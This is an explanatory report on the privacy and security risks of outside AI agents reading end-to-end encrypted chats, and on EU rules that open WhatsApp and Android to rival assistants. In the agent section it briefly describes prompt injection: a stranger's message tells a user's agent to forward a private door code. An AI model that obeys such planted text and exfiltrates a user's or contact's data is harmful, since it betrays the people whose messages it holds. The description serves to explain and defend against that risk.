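# Security risks of letting outside AI agents into encrypted messaging platforms

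## What do end-to-end encryption, AI agents and interoperability mean here?

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys, so the service that delivers a message cannot read it. WhatsApp, Apple's iMessage and the nonprofit app Signal all use it by default, for billions of people. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by reading data and using tools such as apps, rather than only answering questions. An outside agent is one run by a company other than the one that runs the messaging service or makes the phone's operating system. Companies that make agents want them to work inside people's messages, because people arrange much of their lives there, and European law now requires the largest platforms to provide some of the access they would need.

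### Following one message

Ana, a hypothetical user, talks to nearly everyone she knows through one encrypted messaging app and has signed up for an AI agent from an unrelated company. Her friend Ben writes to her, "Can you fetch Leo from school on Thursday at four? The door code is 4471."

Ben's message to Ana goes to the platform's servers and from there to her phone (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024, *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*). Before it leaves Ben's phone, the app encrypts it, turning readable text (plaintext) into a scrambled form (ciphertext) that nobody can practically unscramble without the right secret key. Ana's phone created that key and keeps it, and the platform has no copy. The servers therefore handle only ciphertext, which Ana's phone turns back into plaintext. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* also says that encryption and decryption happen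 on the phones, and that the keys change with every message. WhatsApp's European privacy policy (2026) states that if Ana's phone is off, the servers keep the encrypted message for up to 30 days while they try to deliver it, and delete it once it arrives.

The guarantee covers partial information about a message as well as its full text. Under the formal definition, an attacker who has the ciphertext, the message's length and any realistic amount of computing power cannot guess any function of the content noticeably better than chance. The platform therefore cannot work out whether Ben's message contains the word "door", or even what letter it starts with.

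Cryptographers have good reason to trust the Signal protocol, the encryption scheme behind Signal and WhatsApp. In November 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "Signal"*, Google DeepMind researchers used AI agents to prove several of the protocol's key guarantees in a form that a computer can check. They found no new flaws in the portions they examined. When they ran the same method on old versions with known flaws, it caught them.

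A proof about a protocol does not cover the app that is supposed to follow it, and WhatsApp's source code is not public. The Texas attorney general sued Meta, WhatsApp's owner, in May 2026, alleging that the app lacks the encryption it advertises (Ars Technica, *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption*, 2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, who consulted for Facebook for about two weeks in 2016, had already examined a class action making a similar allegation and found no solid evidence in the complaint (Cryptography Engineering, *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*). Green argued that an app that copied out nearly everyone's messages would almost certainly leave traces in code that outsiders can reverse-engineer, but admitted that this does not rule out a backdoor. This is a good argument against secret mass copying, but it also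 shows how much the privacy of messages depends on the software at either end.

### What the service still learns

Encryption covers the content of Ben's message but not the metadata, which is information such as who wrote to whom, when, how often, and how long the message was. A server needs some of this metadata to deliver messages. WhatsApp also collects group names, the contacts a user chooses to upload, the phone's IP address and a rough location worked out from that address. So the platform can know that Ben wrote to Ana at 8:12 on Tuesday and that she answered two minutes later, but not that they were discussing picking someone up from school.

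This kind of metadata is useful to investigators. According to an FBI guide described in Rolling Stone's *FBI Document Says the Feds Can Get Your WhatsApp Data*, WhatsApp responds to certain surveillance requests by supplying the source and destination of a targeted user's messages every 15 minutes, but never the text.

How much user data a service keeps is partly a design choice. Signal (2026) published its response to a grand jury subpoena that covered 37 phone numbers and sought only the times each account was created and last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account, Signal had nothing for the relevant period on another 24, and it handed over what it had on the remaining six.

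### Where the protection stops

An endpoint is a device or program where an encrypted message turns back into readable text. Ana's phone is one, and so is her laptop if she has linked it to her account. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), a draft for the body that writes internet standards, uses a broader definition, in which an "end" may be a person, a device, or a set of devices that one person controls.

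Wherever one draws that boundary, encryption no longer protects a message once it is readable inside it. Knodel and colleagues compare this to a letter. If Ben sends Ana an encoded letter, no technical measure can both let her read it and stop her from showing the decoded page to someone else. The comparison is imperfect, they note, because Ana would have to decide to show someone the letter, whereas a phone or an app can send out readable copies automatically, and most users would find that very hard to notice.

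Encrypted messages can be read without breaking the encryption when their text is available at, or just beyond, an endpoint. The FBI recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after the app was gone, because the phone had stored the previews that appear in notifications. Schneier on Security covered the case in April 2026 and later noted that Apple had fixed the problem. Germany's customs office has read suspects' chats by linking a police computer to their accounts. Cloud backups are a more ordinary example, since some send readable copies of a whole message history to a company's servers.

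An agent that reads Ana's messages gets them at the same point, after decryption. The difference is that Ana asked for it.

### What an agent is made of

An agent is built around a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The model works from the text that the surrounding software gives it: the developer's instructions, Ana's request, and any data the agent has fetched. Engineers call this text the context, and the space available for it the context window.

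The same software gives the model tools. Suppose Ana asks when she has to be at the school. The model produces a line of text in a fixed format that requests a search of her messages for "school". The software runs the search and adds Ben's message to the context. The model then runs again and produces the answer, four o'clock on Thursday. With more tools, the loop can continue, for example to add a calendar entry and then send Ben a reply.

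An agent's memory consists of notes that the software saves from earlier sessions and puts back into the context when they look useful. Ana doesn't have to explain twice who Leo is, but the door code may stay in the agent's storage long after she and Ben have deleted the chat.

An AI model needs readable text to summarise a conversation, search it or draft a reply, because secure encryption, by its formal definition, lets the model extract nothing meaningful from ciphertext. Computing directly on encrypted text is possible in theory, but Knodel and colleagues judged it far too slow for a language model. Someone's endpoint must therefore supply the readable text.

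That text often leaves the phone, because large models need data-centre hardware and a phone can run only smaller, less capable ones. If Ana's agent runs in the cloud, her question about the school sends Ben's door code to the agent company's servers. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) observes that people tend to treat an assistant as a personal possession, although it belongs to a corporation that controls access to the data.

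Unlike an ordinary search function, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which an AI system reads text as data and then follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. This can happen because instructions and data reach the model as text in the same context. For example, a stranger might send Ana a message telling her agent to forward the door code. If the agent does so, the result is exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who should not have it.

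### Why regulators want the platforms open

Meta owns WhatsApp, which has roughly three billion users, and also makes Meta AI, an assistant built into the app. It can therefore decide whether competing assistants can reach those users. If Meta blocks an assistant Ana wants to use, she cannot easily switch to another app, because Ben and everyone else she talks to would have to switch too.

An interoperability mandate is a legal duty on a platform to let other companies' products work with its own. The aim is to let Ana choose an assistant on its merits, even if the app her friends use comes with a rival one. In Europe, such duties come mainly from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to the largest platforms, though general competition law can have a similar effect. Regulators have already intervened over assistants. The News International's *WhatsApp beta to let you add up to 5 AI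 agents to chats* (2026) reported in September that the EU had just forced Meta to let rival assistants back onto the interface that outside companies use to exchange messages with WhatsApp users.

"Interoperability" also has an older sense, in which people on different messaging apps can write to each other. Knodel calls that an important goal for a healthy internet but warns that it takes careful design and a great deal of cooperation. The case for it does not fully apply to agents. If Ben wrote to Ana from another company's app, the two apps could still, in principle, pass the message along as ciphertext, whereas an agent needs the plaintext to be useful.

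Platforms can object to any duty to let agents in by arguing that every outside product with access to messages is one more place from which someone could steal them. This objection can be both correct and self-serving. The weight it deserves depends heavily on what the outside agent can see and do.

### Three levels of access

The most limited arrangement is an own-chat agent, which can read only its own conversation with Ana. In a WhatsApp test version for iPhones, for example, users can connect up to five agents of their own and talk to them inside the app, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents on iOS* (2026). The agent's company receives what Ana types because she is writing to the agent. Knodel and colleagues see little threat to encryption in such standalone assistants, as long as the provider does not give users the impression that the assistant's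 chat is end-to-end encrypted. The agent cannot read Ben's messages unless Ana pastes them in. Doing so would not break encryption, as Knodel and Fábrega note, but it might well betray Ben's trust.

Some designs are borderline cases. In early 2025, for example, a WhatsApp user could bring Meta AI into a conversation between people by typing its name, and it could read only the messages that named it and direct replies to those messages.

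A reading agent has access to the chats between people. Ana can ask it what she has promised to do this week, and it will search everything, including Ben's message and a family group with two hundred unread posts. This access starts to make an agent really useful, but it also means that her choice to use one affects the people she talks to. Ben sent his message to Ana, not to the company behind her agent. That company is therefore a third party in Knodel and colleagues' sense, neither the sender nor the intended recipient, and Ben may not know it exists. End-to-end encryption protects his words if hackers break into the platform, a government demands them from it, or one of its employees snoops. If the agent's company can read his words on its servers, he has no such protection there.

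An acting agent can also send messages or do things in other apps. It answers Ben, puts the school run in Ana's calendar and books a taxi. The answer comes from Ana's account and uses her keys, so Ben cannot tell from the encryption whether she wrote it. Mistakes are also harder to catch before they do harm. If a reading agent that reports only to Ana garbles a summary, she may notice in time, but an acting agent may already have sent the door code to the wrong person.

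Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, said in Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025) that such an agent would need a user's Signal contacts and messages to do its work, and that this access itself gives attackers a way in. In The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026), Whittaker said that "our encryption no longer matters" if an attacker can hijack the context window of an agent with almost unrestricted control of the device. Whittaker has an interest in the argument because Signal's appeal is its privacy, but the mechanism is real. It applies to an acting agent with free access to Ana's phone, and much less to an own-chat agent that has never received any of Ben's messages.

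## How can an outside agent get to see private messages?

How much an agent can see depends largely on how it gets access. A user can message the agent like a friend, link it to their messaging account as they would another laptop, or let it read their messages through the operating system. WhatsApp designed some of these methods with agents in mind. Others use features built for other purposes, and the messaging company often has little control over how agents use them.

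### A contact in its own chat

Businesses have long used software to answer customers through the WhatsApp Business API, and an AI agent can answer messages to a company's number as easily as a booking program can. Meta runs the Cloud API, which has been the only version on offer since October 2025, according to *Architecture and Security*, the documentation of 360dialog, a firm that connects businesses to WhatsApp.

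According to Meta's *Data Privacy & Security*, when Ana writes to an agent on the Business API, the Cloud API manages the encryption keys on behalf of the agent's company. Her message is therefore readable inside a Meta service before it reaches the company. Meta keeps messages there in encrypted storage for up to 30 days, partly so that it can resend them. Meta has obtained SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 reports, which are standard outside checks on security practice. These reports cover Meta's service but not the agent's company, which decides which AI model gets Ana's messages and how long to keep them.

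Ana may also end up talking to an agent she didn't choose. Meta offers businesses its own agent, which answers customers from a company's catalogues and files, books appointments and hands difficult conversations to a human, according to Meta's *About the WhatsApp Business Platform*. In September 2026, Meta made it easier for businesses to attach other companies' agents to WhatsApp. *Meta adds simplified third-party AI support to WhatsApp* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that brands could now set up their preferred agent without much coding knowledge, and *You can now let AI handle the setup of your Meta WhatsApp* (Hale, 2026) reported that AI could do the setup. If Leo's school answers parents this way, an agent may read Ana's question about Thursday, but it sees only what parents write to the school.

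WhatsApp is now testing a version for individuals, in which Ana brings her own agent. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents* (2026) describes how it works on Android. Ana opens the app's settings and gives the agent a name and a photo. WhatsApp creates a chat for it and generates an API key, a code that one program uses to identify itself to another. She pastes the key into the service that hosts her agent. The agent can then read and answer what she writes in that chat. Each account can hold up to five agents, including simple bots that follow fixed commands and don't use AI.

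The agent cannot open Ana's other chats, her contacts or her media, and she cannot add it to a group. KNTS reported in *WhatsApp may let users connect up to five third-party AI agents* that WhatsApp's Help Center does not classify chats with the agent as end-to-end encrypted, because a Meta service manages them for the agent's developer. Ana also cannot set her messages in these chats to disappear, though she could in a chat with Ben.

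Ana approves the connection herself and can end it by removing the agent or generating a new key. The key gives full control over the agent, as WABetaInfo noted of the iPhone version, so someone who stole it could presumably read what she writes to the agent from then on and answer in its place. Removing the agent cuts it off at once, but it leaves the old conversation in Ana's app and does not take back anything the developer has already received.

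The test reached Android in early September and iPhones on 22 September. Only a very limited number of users in some countries had it on either platform, and WhatsApp had given no date for a general release.

An agent confined to its own chat on WhatsApp may still have wide powers elsewhere. 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp will soon let users chat with up to five third-party AI* points out that people use messaging apps to give orders to agents that run on their own computers or in the cloud. If Ana's agent can open the files and email on her laptop, messages in the WhatsApp chat can direct it to do so. WhatsApp can keep the agent out of Ben's messages on its own service, but it can't control the agent's other tools.

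### A linked device

People were connecting agents to WhatsApp well before this test. Many did so after OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI agent, became popular. A common technique relies on linked devices. These are extra devices or programs that a user adds to a messaging account, and they receive readable copies of the messages.

WhatsApp built device linking so that people could use their accounts on a computer. Once Ana has linked her laptop, Ben's phone encrypts one copy of each message he sends her for her phone and another for the laptop. A connector is a program that takes the laptop's place. It receives its own encrypted copy of each message, decrypts it with its own keys and passes the text to an agent.

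Such an agent can see roughly what Ana would see on a linked laptop, including her family group and her chat with Ben. It can also send messages from her account, so an agent using this route can go straight to the acting level. A connector's maker may offer only a few functions, but the connector is still linked to the whole account.

One commercial example comes from Blueticks, which sells WhatsApp automation. *Connect Claude Code to WhatsApp in 2026* (Roth, 2026) explains how to let Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, send WhatsApp messages and read the replies. The agent can then tell a programmer at lunch that a job has finished, and wait for approval before doing anything irreversible. It uses the programmer's own number, linked through either WhatsApp Web, the browser version, or a "hosted 24/7 gateway".

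A connector on Ana's computer decrypts messages there, although the agent may then send them to a model in the cloud. A hosted gateway runs on someone else's servers, so it keeps working while her computer is off, but her messages become readable on those servers. Ben's door code might then pass through systems run by both the connector's maker and the agent's maker.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for joining AI models to tools. A small program called a server gives the agent a list of tools, such as one for reading a chat and one for sending a message, and carries out the agent's requests. Whapi.Cloud, another provider of access to WhatsApp, generates its list of tools automatically from the technical description of its interface. A developer needs only one block of settings to give an agent all of them, so an agent meant only to send reminders also gets all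 the other tools unless someone removes them.

Whapi.Cloud's guide does not cover the official Business API, and the Blueticks connector does not use it. This puts users at some risk because WhatsApp does not welcome bots on personal accounts. 9to5Mac reports that many people who set one up to talk to their agents discovered that it could get their accounts banned. Telegram, by contrast, welcomes bots and has become one of the main places where people give their agents instructions. It had less to protect in one respect, since its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted.

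Ana can cut off a connector by removing it from her list of linked devices, but this doesn't delete the messages it has already copied. WhatsApp can take the much more drastic step of banning her account, in which case she loses every conversation on it, and nobody asks Ben at any point.

A linked device gives an agent far more access than it needs to message a user when a job finishes. WhatsApp's new agent chats would allow such notifications without exposing anyone else's messages. But they don't let an agent search a user's conversations or answer her friends, so demand for unofficial connectors will probably persist.

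### Through the operating system

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, summarise and reply to conversations in Apple's Messages app on a Mac. It covers iMessage as well as ordinary text messages (SMS) and their newer replacement, RCS. It works in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's agents for longer tasks and for programming, but not in regular ChatGPT chats. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's suggested requests, including one to check the user's calendar and reply to a friend with some free times for dinner, which involves reading messages, sending one and using another app.

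Apple did not build a special entrance for this. OpenAI told Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, that the plugin uses existing features of macOS, the Mac's operating system. The user has to grant it three permissions:

- Full Disk Access lets it read the message history. Messages keeps its history in a database file, and macOS refuses to let other programs open that file without this permission, as the documentation for AiMessage, a separate tool that works in a similar way, explains.
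- AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac programs, lets it operate Messages. AiMessage sends its messages this way, and macOS asks for the user's consent before one app may control another.
- Accessibility, a permission intended for software such as screen readers, lets it work with what other apps display. Apple's *Mac User Guide* advises granting it only to trusted apps, because it also opens up contacts, calendars and other information.

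These permissions are much broader than the task requires. Ana cannot grant Full Disk Access for her chat with Ben alone, or even for Messages alone. OpenAI told Sataua that ChatGPT builds no index of a user's messages and opens them only when a request requires it. These limits are useful, but they depend on OpenAI's software behaving as described, because macOS already lets the app read the whole history.

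ChatGPT has a separate check for sending messages. By default, it shows the user the message and its recipients and waits for approval. The user can approve a single message or always allow sending to a particular chat, which removes the final review for that chat. iClarified (2026) reported that OpenAI warns against always allowing sending unless the risk is acceptable. Users can withdraw the permission in the app's settings.

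ChatGPT's desktop app stores conversations on the user's computer by default, so text it takes from Messages does not automatically end up in OpenAI's long-term storage. But OpenAI still processes the conversation, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* points out, so its model works on Ben's message even if the saved answer stays on Ana's Mac. If Ana chooses to keep the conversation in the cloud, the text stays there under the same rules as her other chats, and ChatGPT may also use it for its memory.

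Ana approves all this and can revoke the permissions in her Mac's settings. Administrators of a company's ChatGPT Business account can switch the plugin off for everyone, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). Apple could presumably restrict the permissions in a future version of macOS. The company did not immediately respond when Fortune asked whether it had expected agents to use them this way.

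ChatGPT can also reach messages without a dedicated plugin. It can read the screen, click and type in any app the user allows, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. In principle that could include WhatsApp or Signal on Ana's computer, even without their makers' approval. Another optional feature, Computer History, records what the user does in selected Mac apps, as events rather than screenshots, so that ChatGPT can refer to it later. It is off by default for business customers.

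On Android, an outside agent can also read messages through two permissions that the phone's owner, not the messaging company, grants. An app with notification access can read other apps' notifications and often reply through them. It sees new messages as they arrive, or as much of them as the notification shows, but not the older history. An app with accessibility permission can read the screen and press buttons.

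App actions, by contrast, work only if the messaging app supports them. According to the digital rights group EFF, WhatsApp lets Gemini, Google's assistant, place calls and send messages through it, but Signal offers no such link. A user can still let Gemini read and answer Signal's notifications through a Google feature called Utilities. Once messages appear in notifications, Signal depends on its users to keep other software from reading them. Users can do this by revoking notification access or setting the messaging app to leave message text out of its notifications.

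### The platform's own assistant

Gemini on an Android phone, Siri on an iPhone and Meta AI in WhatsApp are built-in assistants, not outside agents, because each is made by the company that makes the operating system or app. They are a useful comparison because people sometimes assume that built-in assistants keep messages private and outside agents do not.

In July 2025, Google told Android users that Gemini would soon help them use WhatsApp and other apps even if they had turned off its activity history. Information Security Buzz reported in its headline that Gemini could now access WhatsApp by default, which made the change sound broader than it was. Google said that Gemini does not read users' WhatsApp messages, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also found that, by default, it cannot access the text inside secure messaging apps.

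Google receives the messages that a user composes with Gemini. Under the default settings EFF described, Google keeps them indefinitely, may show them to human reviewers and uses them to train its products. If the user turns the history off, Google still keeps them for 72 hours. So if Ana dictates her reply to Ben through Gemini, Google gets a copy of a message that WhatsApp cannot read. For incoming notifications, EFF could not find documentation of what the Utilities feature collects or sends to Google.

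In the older version of Siri that EFF examined, a WhatsApp message dictated by the user went to Apple's servers along with the recipient's phone number. Apple said it kept no transcript unless the user had opted in. Siri read out unread messages and summarised notifications on the device. The new Siri AI, which can work with the contents of Messages, combines processing on the device with Private Cloud Compute, servers designed so that Apple cannot see the requests they handle. An outside company can still be involved if the user chooses to connect Siri to ChatGPT. Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac* explains how to do this.

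Unlike outside companies, Meta can build its assistant into WhatsApp and decide what that assistant may see. WhatsApp has been testing AI summaries of unread messages, which require reading chats between people. Its Advanced Chat Privacy setting turns off AI features in a chat and prevents people from exporting it, according to Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp Privacy Review*. If Ben turns this on, he has some control over what happens to his messages inside WhatsApp, but it probably would not stop an agent on Ana's computer from reading her screen.

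### The routes and the three levels of access

| Route | Own chat | Reads chats between people | Sends messages or acts | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Business API | Yes | Only what the user pastes in | Replies in its own chat; other powers depend on its other tools | The user, by ending the chat; Meta, by closing the company's access |
| WhatsApp's agent test | Yes | Only what the user pastes in | Same as above | The user, by removing the agent or resetting the key; Meta |
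| Linked device or connector | Yes, but with far more access than this needs | Yes, across the account | Yes, as the user | The user, by unlinking it; WhatsApp, by banning the account |
| ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages | Not needed | Yes, including old messages on the Mac | Yes, with approval for each message by default | The user; a workplace administrator |
| Notification access on Android | Not needed | New messages only, as far as the notification shows them | Often, by replying to a notification | The user |
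| Screen reading and control | Not needed | Whatever the permitted apps display | Yes | The user |
| Gemini on Android | Yes, in its own app | Notifications, if the user allows it | Yes, including through WhatsApp | The user; WhatsApp, for actions inside its app |
| Siri on Apple devices | Yes | Yes, for features such as summaries and reading aloud | Yes | The user |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Yes | Messages that name it; summaries of unread chats in testing | Replies when someone names it | The user, in part, through chat settings; Meta |

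## What do the interoperability rules require platforms to open?

The EU's measures on messaging apps and AI assistants do not oblige any messaging company to hand private chats to its rivals, despite a common complaint that EU law does this. The closest requirement applies to Android phones, where Google must, by August 2027, let outside agents see the screen and operate other apps if the phone's owner agrees. Regulators had little to do with the routes that now give outside agents the widest view of people's chats. OpenAI built its plugin for Apple Messages on permissions that macOS already offered, and connectors use device linking whether or not WhatsApp approves.

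These measures rest on two kinds of law. The DMA gives a fixed list of duties to gatekeepers, the very large platforms that businesses need in order to reach consumers. Article 7 concerns messaging services, and Article 6(7) concerns operating systems. General competition law has no such list, so a regulator has to show that a dominant company abused its position. The European Commission, the EU's executive and competition enforcer, is trying to show this in a case about AI assistants on WhatsApp.

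### Messages between different apps

Article 7 lets people on different messaging apps write to each other. If Ben leaves WhatsApp for a small new app, its maker can ask Meta to connect the two, and Ana can keep chatting with him from WhatsApp. The connection covers text, images, voice messages, videos and other files, and Meta may not charge for it.

Gatekeepers must open messaging functions in stages, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), part of a review of the DMA. Chats between two people come first, followed by group chats within two years of a gatekeeper's designation and voice and video calls within four. Meta published its terms for connecting to WhatsApp in March 2024 and its terms for Facebook Messenger that November, after the Commission granted it extra time. Both sets of terms have covered group chats since September 2025, and calls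 are due in September 2027.

By April 2026 the Commission had designated only these two messaging services, so Article 7 did not require Apple to connect iMessage to any other service. Meta challenged its designation in court, but in June the EU's General Court annulled it only for Marketplace, Meta's classified ads service (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

Few companies have used the right so far. Two startups, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched apps in November 2025 that exchange messages with WhatsApp. BirdyChat combines messaging with productivity tools, while Haiket focuses on voice and transcribes speech in real time. Several other services have expressed interest but have not connected, and the Commission considers it too early to judge the effect.

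The law explicitly requires a gatekeeper to preserve the level of security it gives its own users, including end-to-end encryption, across the connected services. Meta may also take measures to stop another service from endangering WhatsApp's integrity, security or privacy, as long as they are strictly necessary and proportionate and Meta can justify them. Meta may collect and exchange only the personal data that the connection needs, and users of both services can choose not to use the connection. An app that decrypted Ana's messages on its own servers before passing them to Ben would presumably fail these conditions, and Meta could refuse to connect it.

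The protection is weaker after a message arrives. Once Ben's new app decrypts Ana's message on his phone, it could pass the text to an AI model, as any messaging app could. With a feature like Haiket's transcription, the risk depends a lot on whether the transcription runs on the phone or in a data centre.

Article 7 probably does not give an AI company the right to connect its assistant to WhatsApp. That right belongs to providers of "number-independent interpersonal communications services", the EU's term for messaging and calling services that do not connect to the ordinary phone network. EU telecoms law defines these as services for direct, interactive exchanges between a limited number of people, who choose whom they address. An AI company might argue that Ana's chat with its assistant counts, because the law accepts exchanges with a company when at least one side is human. But a messaging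 service carries what other people write, whereas an assistant writes the replies itself. The law firm Steptoe also concluded that Article 7 serves rival communications providers and not AI assistants. Even if an assistant did qualify, it could chat with Ana but could not see her conversations with anyone else.

An AI company could have a stronger case for access if it launched a real messaging app with an agent inside it. It could then request a connection like any other provider, and its agent could read whatever WhatsApp users wrote to people on the new app. Meta would probably object that this lowers the level of security, and the AI company would point to the AI features in WhatsApp itself. The wording of Article 7 does not settle which side is right.

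### WhatsApp and rival assistants

The dispute over AI assistants concerns the WhatsApp Business API, which lets an assistant be a contact in its own chat. Steptoe explains that none of the DMA's duties properly fits this situation. The Commission therefore turned to Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position (case AT.41034).

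Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, and AI companies began offering their assistants through it. Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2024, and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta did not charge for the assistants' replies to users' questions, according to *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, Schrepel's (2026) analysis of the Commission's full decision.

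On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar companies from using the API if their main service was an AI chatbot or assistant, according to TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law*. An airline, for example, could still use AI to answer its customers. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to assistants already on WhatsApp, which left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant there. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, cites a Reuters report in which a WhatsApp spokesperson said that chatbots had put "a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support".

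Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and on 25 November 2025 it widened the case to cover the new terms, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*. In December it imposed interim measures, temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues. The authority had sought to suspend the restrictions for Italy's 37 million WhatsApp users, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. The Commission opened its own case on 4 December, initially excluding Italy, and added it the following April.

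In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it might impose interim measures too. Meta readmitted the assistants on 4 March but charged them for every message. According to Schrepel, the price ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323, depending on the country. At those rates, an assistant that sent one user 20 replies a day would owe Meta between €29 and €79 a month. The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Meta then offered a month of free access, starting on 13 May, while the two sides discussed a settlement.

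The Commission imposed interim measures on 9 June, giving Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, according to its press release, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. The EU's competition chief, Ribera (2026), said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission has imposed interim measures only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

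The legal reasoning is also new. In 1998 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on whether an Austrian newspaper could use a competitor's home-delivery network. Since then, a dominant company has generally been free to refuse rivals access to its infrastructure unless they cannot do without it. In February 2025 the court dropped that condition for platforms that a company has developed for others to use. It did so in the Android Auto case, which arose after Google kept an app for charging electric cars off its dashboard system. Schrepel found that the WhatsApp order is the first Commission decision to apply the newer rule. Because Meta had built the API for other companies and let them use it, the Commission held that "access does not need to be indispensable".

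Soon after the order, Steptoe expected the main investigation to depend on whether assistants need WhatsApp. The order's full text, which the Commission published on 20 October 2026, makes that less likely, although the courts may disagree.

The Commission rejected Meta's main arguments, which were that assistants did not need access to WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta complained publicly that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Ribera answered that Meta only had to return to its earlier practice.

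Meta's objection to the price has merit. Schrepel notes that no earlier Commission order under Article 102 had set a price of zero, and this one leaves open what fee would be lawful. But Meta itself had chosen the free terms, and a rival that pays for every answer can hardly compete with the app owner's own assistant.

The Commission also held that Meta could not argue that access would weaken its incentive to invest, because Meta had already decided to grant that access. This reasoning may discourage platforms from opening interfaces if they would find it hard to close them again. WhatsApp's test of personal agents is an interface of this kind, and the order did not require Meta to build it.

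MLex's list of rejected arguments includes neither security nor privacy, and WhatsApp publicly attributed the ban to capacity. Under European law, a company may refuse access that would compromise a platform's integrity or the security of its use, as the Court of Justice accepted in Android Auto. But that defence would have been weak here, because an assistant on the Business API sees what Ana types to it and nothing that Ben sends her. Meta also kept letting other businesses run AI on the same interface, though their customers' messages raise much the same privacy questions.

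Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order, but judges have suspended such measures before. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical data, and the court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal assessment. The Commission later withdrew the measures.

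Even if Meta loses, the order requires it only to let users message an assistant in its own chat. The order does not give assistants the right to read conversations between people or to send messages from a user's account.

### AI agents on Android phones

The Android decision reaches much further into people's messages. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies, free of charge, the same access to its operating system's features that its own services have. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how this applies to AI services on Android, which about 60% of mobile users in Europe use. The decision covers 11 features, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (Alphabet is Google's parent company).

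It came from a specification procedure, in which the Commission details how a gatekeeper must carry out a duty but does not accuse it of a breach. The result is binding, but the procedure itself cannot lead to a fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

Some of the 11 features concern ways to wake an assistant, or the computing power it can use. Five of the 11 could expose or send messages.

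| Feature | What it could mean for messages | Whose agreement the Commission mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised access to apps' data on the phone | Searching chats that a messaging app has stored there and chosen to share | The user and the app |
| Context-aware intelligence | Reading the screen and suggesting a reply without being asked | The user |
| Ambient data | Following the screen, microphone, camera and speakers in real time | The user, under the same conditions as for Google's services |
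| Structured on-device integration | Sending a message through a function that the messaging app offers | The user and the app |
| Screen automation | Opening a messaging app in a separate virtual window and using it as a person would | The user |

The last column matters to a company like Signal because an agent can search an app's stored data in one place, or use its "send a message" function, only if the app's maker has chosen to offer this. Signal could decline both, but Google must open several of its own apps to outside agents in this way, including Gmail, Phone and Messages (its app for texts and RCS chats).

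For the features that work through the screen, the Commission mentions the user's consent but not the app developer's. In one of its examples, Ana's partner messages her to ask about a flight, and her assistant finds the flight number in her email and displays it. To do that, the assistant has to read the partner's message. With screen automation, an agent could in principle open WhatsApp in the background, find Ben's message about Thursday and type an answer, even if WhatsApp had built nothing to support it.

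A messaging company may still be able to keep outside agents from viewing its app's screen. Android already lets an app block screenshots of its windows, and Signal offers its users a setting that does this. Whether the same protection will stop an outside agent depends on how Google builds the new features, because the decision does not prescribe an exact implementation. The decision does require Google to treat rival agents and Gemini equally. Google can presumably let messaging apps block all agents, including Gemini, but it cannot give Gemini access to the screen while denying it to rivals.

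Equal treatment also limits how much Google can warn people. Google may not impose unnecessarily cumbersome settings or extra steps on users of outside agents, or reserve a feature for the user's default assistant. This prevents Google from using alarming pop-ups to drive people away from a competitor. It could also make it harder to get users to pause before they give an unfamiliar company access to their chats. Google could still show a fuller warning for every assistant, including its own.

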